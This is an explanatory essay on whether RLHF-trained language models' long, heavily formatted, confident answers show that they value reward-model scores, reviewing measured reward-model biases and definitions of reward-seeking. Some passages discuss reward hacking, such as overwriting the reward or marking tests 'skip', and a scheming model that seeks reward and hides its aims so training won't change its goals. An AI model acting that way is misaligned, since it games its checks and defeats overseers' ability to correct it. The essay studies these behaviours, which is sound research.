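# Do verbosity and style habits show that a language model values reward-model scores?

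## How reward models come to favor length, formatting and tone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most well-known chat assistants went through some version of this process.

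Language models trained with reward models tend to write at length, break ordinary prose into bullet points, put phrases in bold and sound confident. Reward models give higher scores to many of these features, even where they add nothing to the answer. The language model may have come to pursue high scores for their own sake, and write long answers because they score well. Or training may only have strengthened some habits that happened to score well, without giving the model any concern for scores. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what reward models favor, how strongly, and how researchers found out.

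### From a preference to a score

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers. For each prompt, developers collect two or more answers and ask a labeler to pick the better one. The labeler may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model such as GPT-4. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

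The reward model is normally a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score, in place of text. The labels contain no numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

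P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the labeler chose A over B, the training loss for that pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

A labeler compares two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A explains the scattering of light in 90 words, the last 20 of which repeat the first 20. Answer B gives the same explanation in 40 words. The labeler picks A. Suppose the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives A a predicted 69% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.37. An update raises A's score and lowers B's. If the gap reaches 2.0, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also have given 69%.

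The label records that A won, but not why. The labeler may have found A clearer, or may have skimmed both answers and assumed the longer one was more thorough. Raising A's score by a given amount lowers the loss equally whichever property of A the network uses to do it, and word count is easy to detect. If longer answers win more often than not across the dataset, adding a little to the score for each extra word will lower the loss.

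The second half of the process trains the language model itself. In this role researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training pushes the policy toward answers with a high score, minus a cost for drifting away from the model it started as. That cost is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It exists because a reward model is only trustworthy on text similar to what it saw in training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the policy that strikes the best balance:

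new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β).

In the sky example, if the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, and the trained reward model scores A 2.0 higher, then with β = 1 the ideal policy writes A about 7 times as often as B. With β = 0.5 it writes A about 55 times as often, and with β = 0.1 about half a billion times as often. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a modest difference in score can lead the policy to write the higher-scoring answer almost every time. The size of the score gaps matters as well as their order, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

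Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, they sample N answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, though in theory it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with one.

### Length

Longer answers win more often. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared preferred and rejected answers in several large datasets. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge two models side by side, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

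Part of the score gap between longer and shorter answers is deserved, because a longer answer often contains more. The rest is length bias, which is extra score for length when the answer is no better. A raw correlation between length and score combines the two, so the better measurements try to separate them.

One way to detect a reward model's bias toward length is to compare its accuracy when the preferred answer is longer with its accuracy when it is shorter. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models trained on a public set of dialogues from Anthropic. The preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B chose the preferred answer 81% of the time when it was longer and 57% of the time when it was shorter. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures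 were 81% and 48%, the second slightly worse than chance. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) tests whether changing an answer's length, but not its meaning, changes which answer a reward model prefers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite answers at other lengths by adding or cutting filler and redundant sentences, and used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning. They counted a pair of answers as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the reward model's ranking, and 47% of 49,861 pairs were. They had selected pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer, so that length could have been the reason for the preference, and 47% is therefore not a general error rate for reward models. They also tested an existing 3-billion-parameter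 reward model on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, and its ranking matched their preference 25% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict an answer's reward-model score from its length alone. Below about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the predicted score rose almost in a straight line with length. Above that, the curve was nearly flat and in some cases sloped slightly down. Individual scores vary considerably around the curve, and averages at single lengths were so noisy that the researchers had to pool answers into bins 25 tokens wide to plot the trend. The curve also includes the effect of any real quality that comes with length, and it is based on one dialogue dataset with fairly short answers. If the shape holds more widely, lengthening an answer from 40 tokens to 90 raises its score a lot, while lengthening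 it from 300 to 600 raises it very little. The simplest remedy, a fixed deduction per token, would then take too little from short answers and too much from long ones.

More flexible remedies exist, and one of them shows how hard it is to tell whether a length bias is gone. In 2025 Huang and colleagues published a correction that requires no retraining. It fits a smooth curve of score against length over a large collection of answers and subtracts the curve from the scores. By one measure, it worked when Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between score and length, with all answers pooled, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

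But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and a pooled correlation can be near zero while the correlation within each prompt is not. So Lamparth and colleagues drew 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and measured the correlation between length and score within each set, which revealed biases that the pooled correlation had missed. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all four newer reward models favored long answers more after the correction than before. For one of them, a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from −0.005 to +0.134. For another, from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On the more general prompts of AlpacaEval, the correction overshot and all four newer models gave higher scores to *shorter* answers, in one case with a correlation of −0.228.

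In the same measurements, before any correction, the within-prompt correlations of the four newer models lay between −0.06 and +0.13. The fifth model, an older one from the OpenAssistant project built on a network called DeBERTa, had correlations of +0.17 on AlpacaEval and +0.30 on GSM8K. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tested DeBERTa alongside newer Skywork models, notes that it was the only model in the set whose developers had not trained it to be free of length bias. The paper also proposes a different correction, which finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and removes it. In the tests by Lamparth and colleagues, this moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models on AlpacaEval. Length bias in current reward models is real but often small, so the strong bias of a reward model from 2023 probably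 doesn't explain a new model's long answers.

### Bold, lists and emoji

Formatting is easier to study than length, because one can delete the asterisks from a sentence without changing its words. For each feature they tested, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers, each consisting of an answer with the feature and a copy without it, and used several scorers to compare them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. An unbiased scorer should be near 50%. GPT-4 Turbo read both answers and generated a verdict. Skywork-Critic also generates a verdict, while the other three scorers output scores.

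| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |

All five models prefer bold text, but they differ on other features. Skywork-Critic almost always chose the version with emoji, while FsfairX almost always chose the version without. This may be because emoji were slightly rarer in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones in FsfairX's training data. OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training meant to remove several known biases. After that training, its preference for bold was weaker, but its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%.

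Not all reward models, therefore, favor emoji. A habit that follows one particular reward model's quirks is better evidence of what a policy has learned than a habit that every reward model would have encouraged.

A small amount of slanted data can create such a quirk. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected one lacked it. Without the additions, the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%, or at most about 500 pairs. For bold text, the same 0.7% share raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

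The design makes the effect look somewhat easier to produce than it would be with ordinary preference data. Because all the natural examples of lists had been removed, the dataset contained no cases in which a list lost to offset the added pairs. But real preference data does have a consistent bias of this kind. In the Chatbot Arena votes, 7.6% of preferred answers used bold, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. When GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, the figures were 43% and 17%. A reward model can learn to favor bold text even if no labeler intends to reward it.

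### Hedging and confidence

Hedging fits the pattern less well, because direct measurements mostly show that reward models disfavor phrases like "I'm not certain, but". Lists from 2023 suggested the opposite by including hedging, along with verbosity, among the symptoms of over-optimization, the stage of training at which a policy's scores keep rising while its answers get worse.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the OpenAssistant DeBERTa reward model on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and replies with different openings. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged openings, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% predicted preference for the plain version.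 Length cannot explain this gap, since hedged openings tend to be longer and this model strongly favors long answers. A preference for confidence doesn't quite explain the results either, because openings that stressed certainty also scored far below plain ones.

The training data has the same slant, but it is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of preferred ones in the preference datasets used to train that reward model. In direct comparisons, labelers chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, but they showed no preference for expressions of certainty.

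One old reward model and some sentence fragments would be weak evidence by themselves. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested several reward models on answers with confidence scores attached, and all of them preferred the high-confidence answers, by varying amounts. Lamparth and colleagues summarize *One Bias After Another* as finding that newer reward models can rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

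On factual questions, with the content held fixed, reward models penalize expressions of doubt. The evidence for the older view, that they favor hedging, comes from other situations. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained under a length penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals, but the evidence was a set of examples, with no measured comparison against a policy trained without the penalty. They also cite work showing that models write more when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate. If a reward model favors length, several sentences of qualification might gain more from their length than they lose from their doubt, but none of these studies measured that tradeoff directly. A reward model may well also score a refusal to answer a risky request differently from a hedged answer such as "I think it's Nouakchott". When a policy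 hedges a lot, then, one cannot assume that its reward model rewarded hedging.

### Habits that match the scorer

Many habits of trained policies match these measurements. Zhang and colleagues found that top-ranked models on AlpacaEval made heavy use of bold text and lists. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models expressed certainty more often than doubt after RLHF, whereas the corresponding base models did the opposite. The match is imperfect, however. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy against a recent Skywork reward model, the policy's stated confidence barely changed until they added a length penalty.

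The formula for the ideal policy predicts the match where it does hold, but the formula covers only how probable each answer becomes. A network could reach those probabilities because training strengthened its tendency to write lists, bold phrases and long paragraphs, one habit at a time. It could also reach them by estimating what will score well and writing that. Both networks write lists as long as the reward model keeps scoring lists highly.

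## What it would mean for a policy to value the scores

Suppose one policy writes lists out of habit and another writes whatever it expects to score well. If both read a news report that reward models now give lists lower scores, the first will keep writing lists, because its habit doesn't depend on what scores well, and the second will stop. Whether a policy values reward-model scores therefore depends partly on what it would do if its beliefs about what scores well changed, and researchers can test that.

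Saying that a network wants or believes something is a convenient shorthand. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) define a motivation as a pattern of computation that favors the actions it believes will lead to some result. This definition is broad enough to cover a tendency to close every opening bracket in a program. They use it to predict a model's outputs and do not claim that the network contains parts resembling motives or beliefs. In this sense, a policy believes that reward models give lists higher scores if it has picked up that information from training or its prompt and its outputs can depend on that information.

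### Wanting long answers, or wanting whatever scores well

Philosophers distinguish two readings of the sentence "Maria wants to read the novel that won the prize." On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), Maria wants to read a particular novel, which happens to have won, perhaps without her knowing. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), she wants to read the winner, whichever book it is. If the judges announce that they miscounted and another novel won, Maria carries on with her book under the first reading but switches to the new winner under the second.

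Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, apply the distinction to language models. "The policy wants to write what reward models rate highly" can mean that it tends to write long answers with bold text and lists, which reward models happen to rate highly. Such a policy needs no concept of a reward model. The sentence can also mean that the policy does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that the rating is a mistake, and writes long answers because it believes reward models rate them highly. Marks and colleagues call this second disposition RM-sycophancy ("RM" for reward model), and they trained a model to have it.

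The *de dicto* disposition combines a general tendency to do what scores well with a belief about what scores well. That belief can be wrong. A policy that had absorbed the claim that hedging raises reward-model scores might hedge on factual questions, where measurements mostly show that hedging lowers scores. Further training would tend to correct this mistake, but it could survive on prompts that training never covered. Training strengthens a reinforced habit, by contrast, because the habit did score well, regardless of what anyone had written about reward models.

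A test of whether a policy values scores or only has a habit of writing long answers must change what the policy believes without changing what training rewards. If developers train a long-winded policy against a new reward model that prefers short answers, its answers will get shorter in either case, because training will weaken the old habit and strengthen a new one. Only a policy that values the scores themselves can switch to short answers based solely on information about the new reward model, before training has rewarded any short answer.

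### Three working definitions

Marks and colleagues say that a language model has an objective if it "behaves consistently with pursuing" that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones not seen in training. The model may have other objectives, even conflicting ones, and it need not represent any of its objectives internally. In this sense, chatbots have the objective of being helpful.

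A policy that consistently writes long answers in new settings could be pursuing length, usefulness or high scores. New settings help distinguish these objectives only if they would lead to different answers there. Marks and colleagues therefore did not accept their model's use of the features it had been trained to use as enough evidence of RM-sycophancy. They looked for features in its answers that training had never reinforced.

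*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has beliefs about its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it thinks will get a good result. A grader is whatever assigns the score or verdict, such as a reward model during training, an automatic checker during testing or a monitor watching a deployed model. The researchers measure reward-seeking by changing the model's beliefs about the grader and observing how much its behavior changes to match.

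A policy might give long answers to 90 of 100 prompts when it believes the grader likes length, and to 87 when it believes the grader likes brevity. Its beliefs about the grader would then barely affect how often it gives long answers. If it gave only 20 long answers when it believed the grader likes brevity, those beliefs would account for most of its long answers, at least on those prompts.

The definition requires the model to represent its grader, so it excludes much high-scoring behavior. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. This is specification gaming, or earning high reward through a solution the designers did not intend, and the agent did not need to be aware that anything was giving out reward. They also exclude a coding model that has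 only learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". A length habit is likewise excluded if it runs without reference to scores. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, because a model's awareness of its own training comes in degrees.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses a stricter test. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, the agent would skip the pizza if that were the only way to get the reward. A chat assistant that met this definition would reliably choose a bad answer that scores well over a good answer that scores badly. Turner introduced the term while arguing that reinforcement learning does not usually produce such agents.

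Turner's definition does not require the agent to represent reward at all, which makes it hard to apply to verbosity. Given a choice between a padded answer that scores well and a concise, better answer that scores badly, a policy with nothing more than a length habit will choose the padded one. If every choice has the same form, the policy will keep choosing the padded answer and will look like a reward optimizer. Telling the two apart requires varied choices, where length earns the high score in some, flattery or a code block in others, and brevity in a few.

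The definitions can also disagree about a single policy. Suppose a policy adds bold text because it believes graders like it, but never gives up a correct answer for a higher score. Højmark and colleagues would count it as reward-seeking to some degree. It fails Turner's test because it keeps choosing the completed task. Marks and colleagues allow a model several objectives at once, so RM-sycophancy could be one of them, but they do not say how consistently the policy would have to pursue scores when doing so conflicted with another goal.

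### Scores as an end and scores as a means

None of this settles whether a policy that pursues scores values them for their own sake. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares two employees who work hard for good performance reviews. One values the reviews themselves, while the other wants a raise, and eventually a nicer house. Likewise, a model that understands its training and deliberately tries to do well by it could pursue a high score as a terminal goal, for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, because the score helps it get something else.

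A model might seek a high score as a means to many different ends. Carlsmith mentions a model that wants its designers to get raises and knows that its high reward will help them. He worries more about a model with goals that extend beyond the current task, which seeks reward so that training won't change those goals and it will have more power to pursue them later. In training, either model would write long answers if it believed they score well.

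Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover models that seek reward either as an end or as a means. Their measurement detects sensitivity to the grader in both cases, so a positive result would not show that a model values scores for their own sake.

Telling the two apart requires a situation in which a high score no longer serves the further purpose. Mallen and Shlegeris describe honest tests, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward for itself should accept, even if it knows that the developers will respond by trying to remove the tendency. A model that wants to keep its influence after training should decline, to keep its aims hidden. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that the model may well not believe it.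 The model could suspect that developers will interrupt the experiment and train against whatever it did. A refusal would then be hard to interpret, because a model that cares only about reward might refuse too.

A policy can also respond to scores without caring about them or anything they would bring it. If it is trying to help users, it may treat a reward model's scores as evidence of what users like, since reward models learn from people's choices.

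### The reward model's score, the stored number and the rater's approval

In RLHF, "reward" can refer to several things, including a person's approval of an answer, the reward model's score for it, and the number that remains after the KL penalty. The training program uses that number to update the policy and may also write it to a log. Carlsmith distinguishes similar parts of the process but treats them as one for most purposes, because an answer that does well by one in training usually does well by the others.

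Reward-model scores don't always match people's preferences. When people had preferred a much shorter answer, the existing reward model that Kim and colleagues tested usually scored the longer one higher. In those cases, a policy that wanted people's approval and knew what they preferred would have written the short answer, while a policy that wanted that reward model's score would usually have written the long one.

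Mallen and Shlegeris note that if a model valued a high number in the log files and could edit them, training would not reinforce the edit unless it also changed the reward used for the update. Redwood Research describes the opposite case, a model that values a high reward in the update itself. If a software bug let this model overwrite that reward, it would do so even if the tests failed and the log recorded a low reward.

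Style habits provide almost no evidence about these last possibilities. Adding bullet points to an answer does not edit a log file, and a policy with no access to the file can get a high stored number only by writing something the reward model scores highly. At most, the length and format of an answer can help distinguish pursuing the reward model's score from pursuing human approval, and both from habit. "Valuing reward-model scores" therefore means valuing the score that the reward model assigns.

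### Three policies that write the same answers

Three policies could each answer "Why is the sky blue?" in 90 words, 20 of them repetition, and write equally long answers to everything else in training. Their scores are identical. The habit policy writes long answers because training strengthened that tendency. The user policy tries to help users and believes that long answers help them. The score policy pursues high scores for their own sake and believes that long answers score well.

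The table gives each policy's expected behavior in four new situations. The policies receive the new information only by reading it, without further training on scores. The unrelated bias in situation (d) could be one that Marks and colleagues used, such as a preference for superfluous code blocks.

| Situation | Habit policy | User policy | Score policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It learns that the scorer now prefers short answers | Long | *Uncertain:* long, unless it infers that users want short answers too | Short |
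| (b) The user asks for brevity, but it knows the scorer still likes length | *Uncertain:* depends on whether length or following instructions is the stronger habit | Short | Long |
| (c) It believes that no grader will score the answer | Long | Long | *Uncertain:* its target is missing |
| (d) It learns that the scorer likes superfluous code blocks | No code block | *Uncertain:* probably no code block | Adds a code block |

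In situation (a), the habit policy and the score policy should give clearly different answers, but the user policy could look like the score policy. If it takes the scorer's new preference as a sign of what users want, it will also shorten its answers. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem, which they call belief transfer, in early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it further on invented documents in which EU law required a particular coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. They solved the problem by giving the grader and another party, such as users, opposite preferences. Here, the policy would learn that the scorer now rewards short answers and that users still prefer long ones. Only the score policy would then have a reason to shorten its answers.

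The setup in (b) resembles the familiar complaint that a chatbot rambles after someone has asked it to be brief. Such rambling is evidence against the user policy, provided the model understood the request. It barely helps distinguish the habit policy from the score policy, because either could produce it. Training rewards following instructions as well as length, so the habit policy has two conflicting habits and may give an answer of intermediate length. The score policy's behavior depends on what it believes will score well. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, and may give a lower score to an answer that ignores a request. A score policy that expected this would keep its answer short, just as the user policy would.

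The score policy might keep writing long answers in situation (c), because a policy whose only aim is a high score has no obvious alternative when there is no score. Højmark and colleagues describe the grader approval it was tracking as "undefined" in that case. Redwood Research finds "genuine ambiguity" in what such a policy would do, and thinks it could plausibly carry on as if it were still in training, because it might be. A policy that had pursued scores as a means to another goal would have no reason to continue, and could pursue that goal directly. Long answers when no grader is present are therefore weak evidence against the score policy. A sharp drop in length would be more informative, because neither the habit policy nor the user policy gives a reason to expect one. The experimenter would still have to make clear that a person was going to read the answer, since the user policy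 might otherwise write less because there was nobody to help.

The new bias in (d) has nothing to do with length, so no length habit could produce the code block. Marks and colleagues distinguish an RM-sycophant, which adopts a preference it learns about only after training, from a model that merely repeats what training reinforced. The user policy is less of a complication than in (a), because a description of the bias as an error is little evidence that users want code blocks. A generally suggestible model might still copy any feature it had just read about, regardless of who was said to like it. Researchers can check for this by attributing the same kind of preference to people or institutions that have no part in scoring the model.

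A negative result in (a) or (d) is harder to interpret than a positive one. The score policy might not believe the news, or might not connect it to the question. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall a newly taught belief when asked directly but still not use it reliably in a task. They also had to revise their training method before it gave consistent results, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model could come from a poor setup as easily as from a lack of reward-seeking.

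Real policies need not match any one column of the table. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "kludges", collections of motivations that apply in different contexts and together earn as much reward in training as single-minded reward-seeking would. For example, a policy might write long chat answers out of habit but adjust its code to what it expects a grader to check. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. Their measurements concern coding tasks, where it is often clear what will earn reward. A strong result there would not establish why the same model writes five paragraphs in answer to a question about the sky.

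Redwood Research also considers a vaguer motive than the pursuit of reward, a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task. A policy with that motive might write long answers because they usually seem to impress whoever is judging, without having any belief about reward models in particular. Unlike a length habit, this motive could adapt to a new kind of task. But telling the policy that one reward model gives higher scores to answers with code blocks might not change its answers.

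## The case that the habits are only reinforced

A policy can become long-winded without computing anything about scores. Each training update makes the answers it has just produced more or less likely, and many such updates are enough to build a habit. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it changes how the network responds to its inputs without giving it anything to want. He suggests replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

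Turner accepts that a capable agent may come to care a little about reward, among other things, but he denies that reward will be its main goal.

### One training step

Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient training. This family of algorithms includes REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and PPO, a refinement that many developers use for RLHF. In the simplest version, the training program samples an answer, obtains its reward and changes each of the policy's parameters by

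step size × reward × slope,

where the slope is how fast the log-probability of the sampled answer rises as that parameter rises.

A toy policy can answer "Why is the sky blue?" in only two ways, long or short. Its single parameter is the log-odds of the long answer. It writes the long answer 20% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386. The long answer earns a reward of 1, the short answer earns 0, and the step size is 1.

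If the policy writes the long answer, the slope is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the log-odds rise by 0.8. If it writes the short answer, the slope is −0.2, but the reward is 0, so the log-odds don't change. The policy writes the long answer 20% of the time, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This raises the log-odds to −1.226 and the chance of a long answer to about 22.7%. After seven average steps, the policy writes the long answer more than half the time, and after twenty, about 90% of the time.

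The reward enters this calculation as a multiplier after the policy has generated its output, and is never part of the policy's input. The arithmetic would be the same if the reward came from a person, a reward model or a program that counts words, and it doesn't require the policy to represent that a scorer exists.

The training step doesn't rule out such knowledge either. Suppose the log-odds of the long answer are a × h + b × s, where a and b are weights. Here h is how active a habit of thoroughness is on this prompt, and s is how active a computation like "long answers score well, so write a long one" is. The update changes a in proportion to h and b in proportion to s. If h = 1 and s = 0, only a grows. If h = 1 and s = 0.1, b also grows, a tenth as fast as a. How much training strengthens the pursuit of scores therefore depends on how much the policy was already pursuing them when it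 wrote the answer.

Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He corrected this in November 2022, because training can also create new computations. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He still expects new behavior to develop most easily from existing concepts. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

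### What else the reward selects for

Turner's main example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing trash, the can and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since its training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button. A robot that cared about putting trash away might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would train the robot to keep pressing it, and less trash would then end up in the can.

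Turner accepts that training selects for high reward but rejects the common argument that it should therefore produce agents that pursue high reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. High reward alone cannot show whether the robot has learned to pursue reward, the goal, or red objects.

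The same holds for verbosity. When a reward model scores long answers highly, selecting for score also selects for length, covering every angle of a question and sounding thorough.

Textbook proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward are another argument for reward-seeking, but Turner points out that they assume the agent keeps trying every action. Under that assumption, a learner would inevitably travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine if the reward were large enough. Real agents do not explore so thoroughly, and an agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

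Language models explore even more narrowly, because training can only reinforce text that the policy samples. Even the formula for the ideal policy only multiplies the probability that the starting model gave an answer. Suppose some strange string of symbols scores 2.0 higher than an ordinary answer, and the starting model would write it once in 10^30 attempts. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would still write it less than once in 10^21 attempts. But a model that has learned from human writing already produces bold text, lists and extra paragraphs, so training can reinforce them. This may partly explain why over-optimized chat answers usually look like exaggerated versions of ordinary ones.

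### Organisms that carry out adaptations

Turner's other reply to the selection argument is that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion about evolution. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, but it did not produce organisms that try to maximize that number.

Evolutionary psychologists made this point long before. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that when organisms behave adaptively other than by chance, it is because past selection built certain mechanisms and present conditions resemble the old ones, and that present selection pressures do not explain the behavior. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their description of individual organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

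The wiki page uses taste as its example. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but they don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences, adds that hunter-gatherers had no chocolate. Taste buds evolved when people were often close to starving and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit, and people still follow them in a world of cheap sweets.

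On this reading, a chat model's long answers resemble a taste for sugar. Training rewarded long answers, and the model still produces them when a user wants one sentence. If the parallel holds, the habit should persist in settings where it brings no reward and fade only when new training acts on it.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, thought the parallel was weak in a comment on the 2022 essay. He noted that many people want descendants who thrive, and he expected further selection to strengthen that desire, so evolution may have partly succeeded in making people value what it selects for. He also doubted Turner's related comparison with reward in the human brain. Turner had argued that people learn to value friends or dogs through the brain's reward system without coming to pursue reward itself. Christiano replied that the brain does much besides reinforcement learning, so what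 people end up wanting is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

In a footnote, Turner gives an example that complicates his own comparison. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He treats this as evidence that reward can become one motive among several.

Another weakness of the parallel is that a language model has usually read about reward models before RLHF begins, while no early human had the concept of inclusive fitness. Natural selection therefore could not favor people who aimed at inclusive fitness.

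### Would aiming at the score earn more?

Christiano's main objection was that once a system understands the world well, a rule such as "choose the action I expect to lead to reward" will tend to earn more reward than "try to complete the task". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, favors whatever earns more reward, so over time it should favor the first rule. He did not claim to have proved this, but he thought that when one model scores better than another on the training measure, that is a strong reason to expect training to find the better one.

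Turner answered that this gives a reason to expect an outcome but doesn't describe the chain of events that would produce it. He gave an example of such a chain: if training rewards an agent in a maze for turning right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, the network has to compute something that distinguishes exits from walls. Training does not similarly require it to compute the value of the memory register that holds its reward.

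Christiano was not satisfied with the reply that an agent may never discover reward-seeking through exploration. He said incomplete exploration would leave an agent pursuing the task only if reward and task completion coincided almost perfectly in practice. With reward models they clearly don't, as the measurements of length and formatting bias show. Whenever a padded answer outscores a better short one, a policy that aims at quality earns less reward than one that aims at the score.

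This is a good argument against expecting RLHF to produce a policy that simply aims to be useful, but a weaker one against habits, because habits can also fit the reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model favors the long answer on 90 prompts out of 100 and the short answer on the other 10, all of which ask for a single fact. A policy that always writes at length gets the higher score on 90 prompts. A policy with two habits, brevity for single facts and length for everything else, gets it on all 100, as would a policy that pursues scores with perfect knowledge of the reward model. The policy that pursues scores has an advantage only on prompts where no existing habit fits and its beliefs about the reward model are accurate.

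Those beliefs may not be very accurate about style. Of the scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested, one almost always chose answers with emoji and another almost always chose answers without them. A policy that used emoji because its training data said reward models favor them would have lost reward under the second scorer. Reinforcement would have produced the rewarded habit without any beliefs about the scorer. In programming tasks, by contrast, an agent can often read the tests that will grade its code and immediately work out what will pass. Christiano's argument therefore seems more likely to hold for coding agents than for a chat model's use of bullet points.

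When two policies have similar scores, factors other than reward also affect which one training produces. Training may reach the simpler one first, or tend toward the one that requires smaller changes to the network. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish between them, however, if each answer has the same probability under both.

### Agents that learn to follow reward

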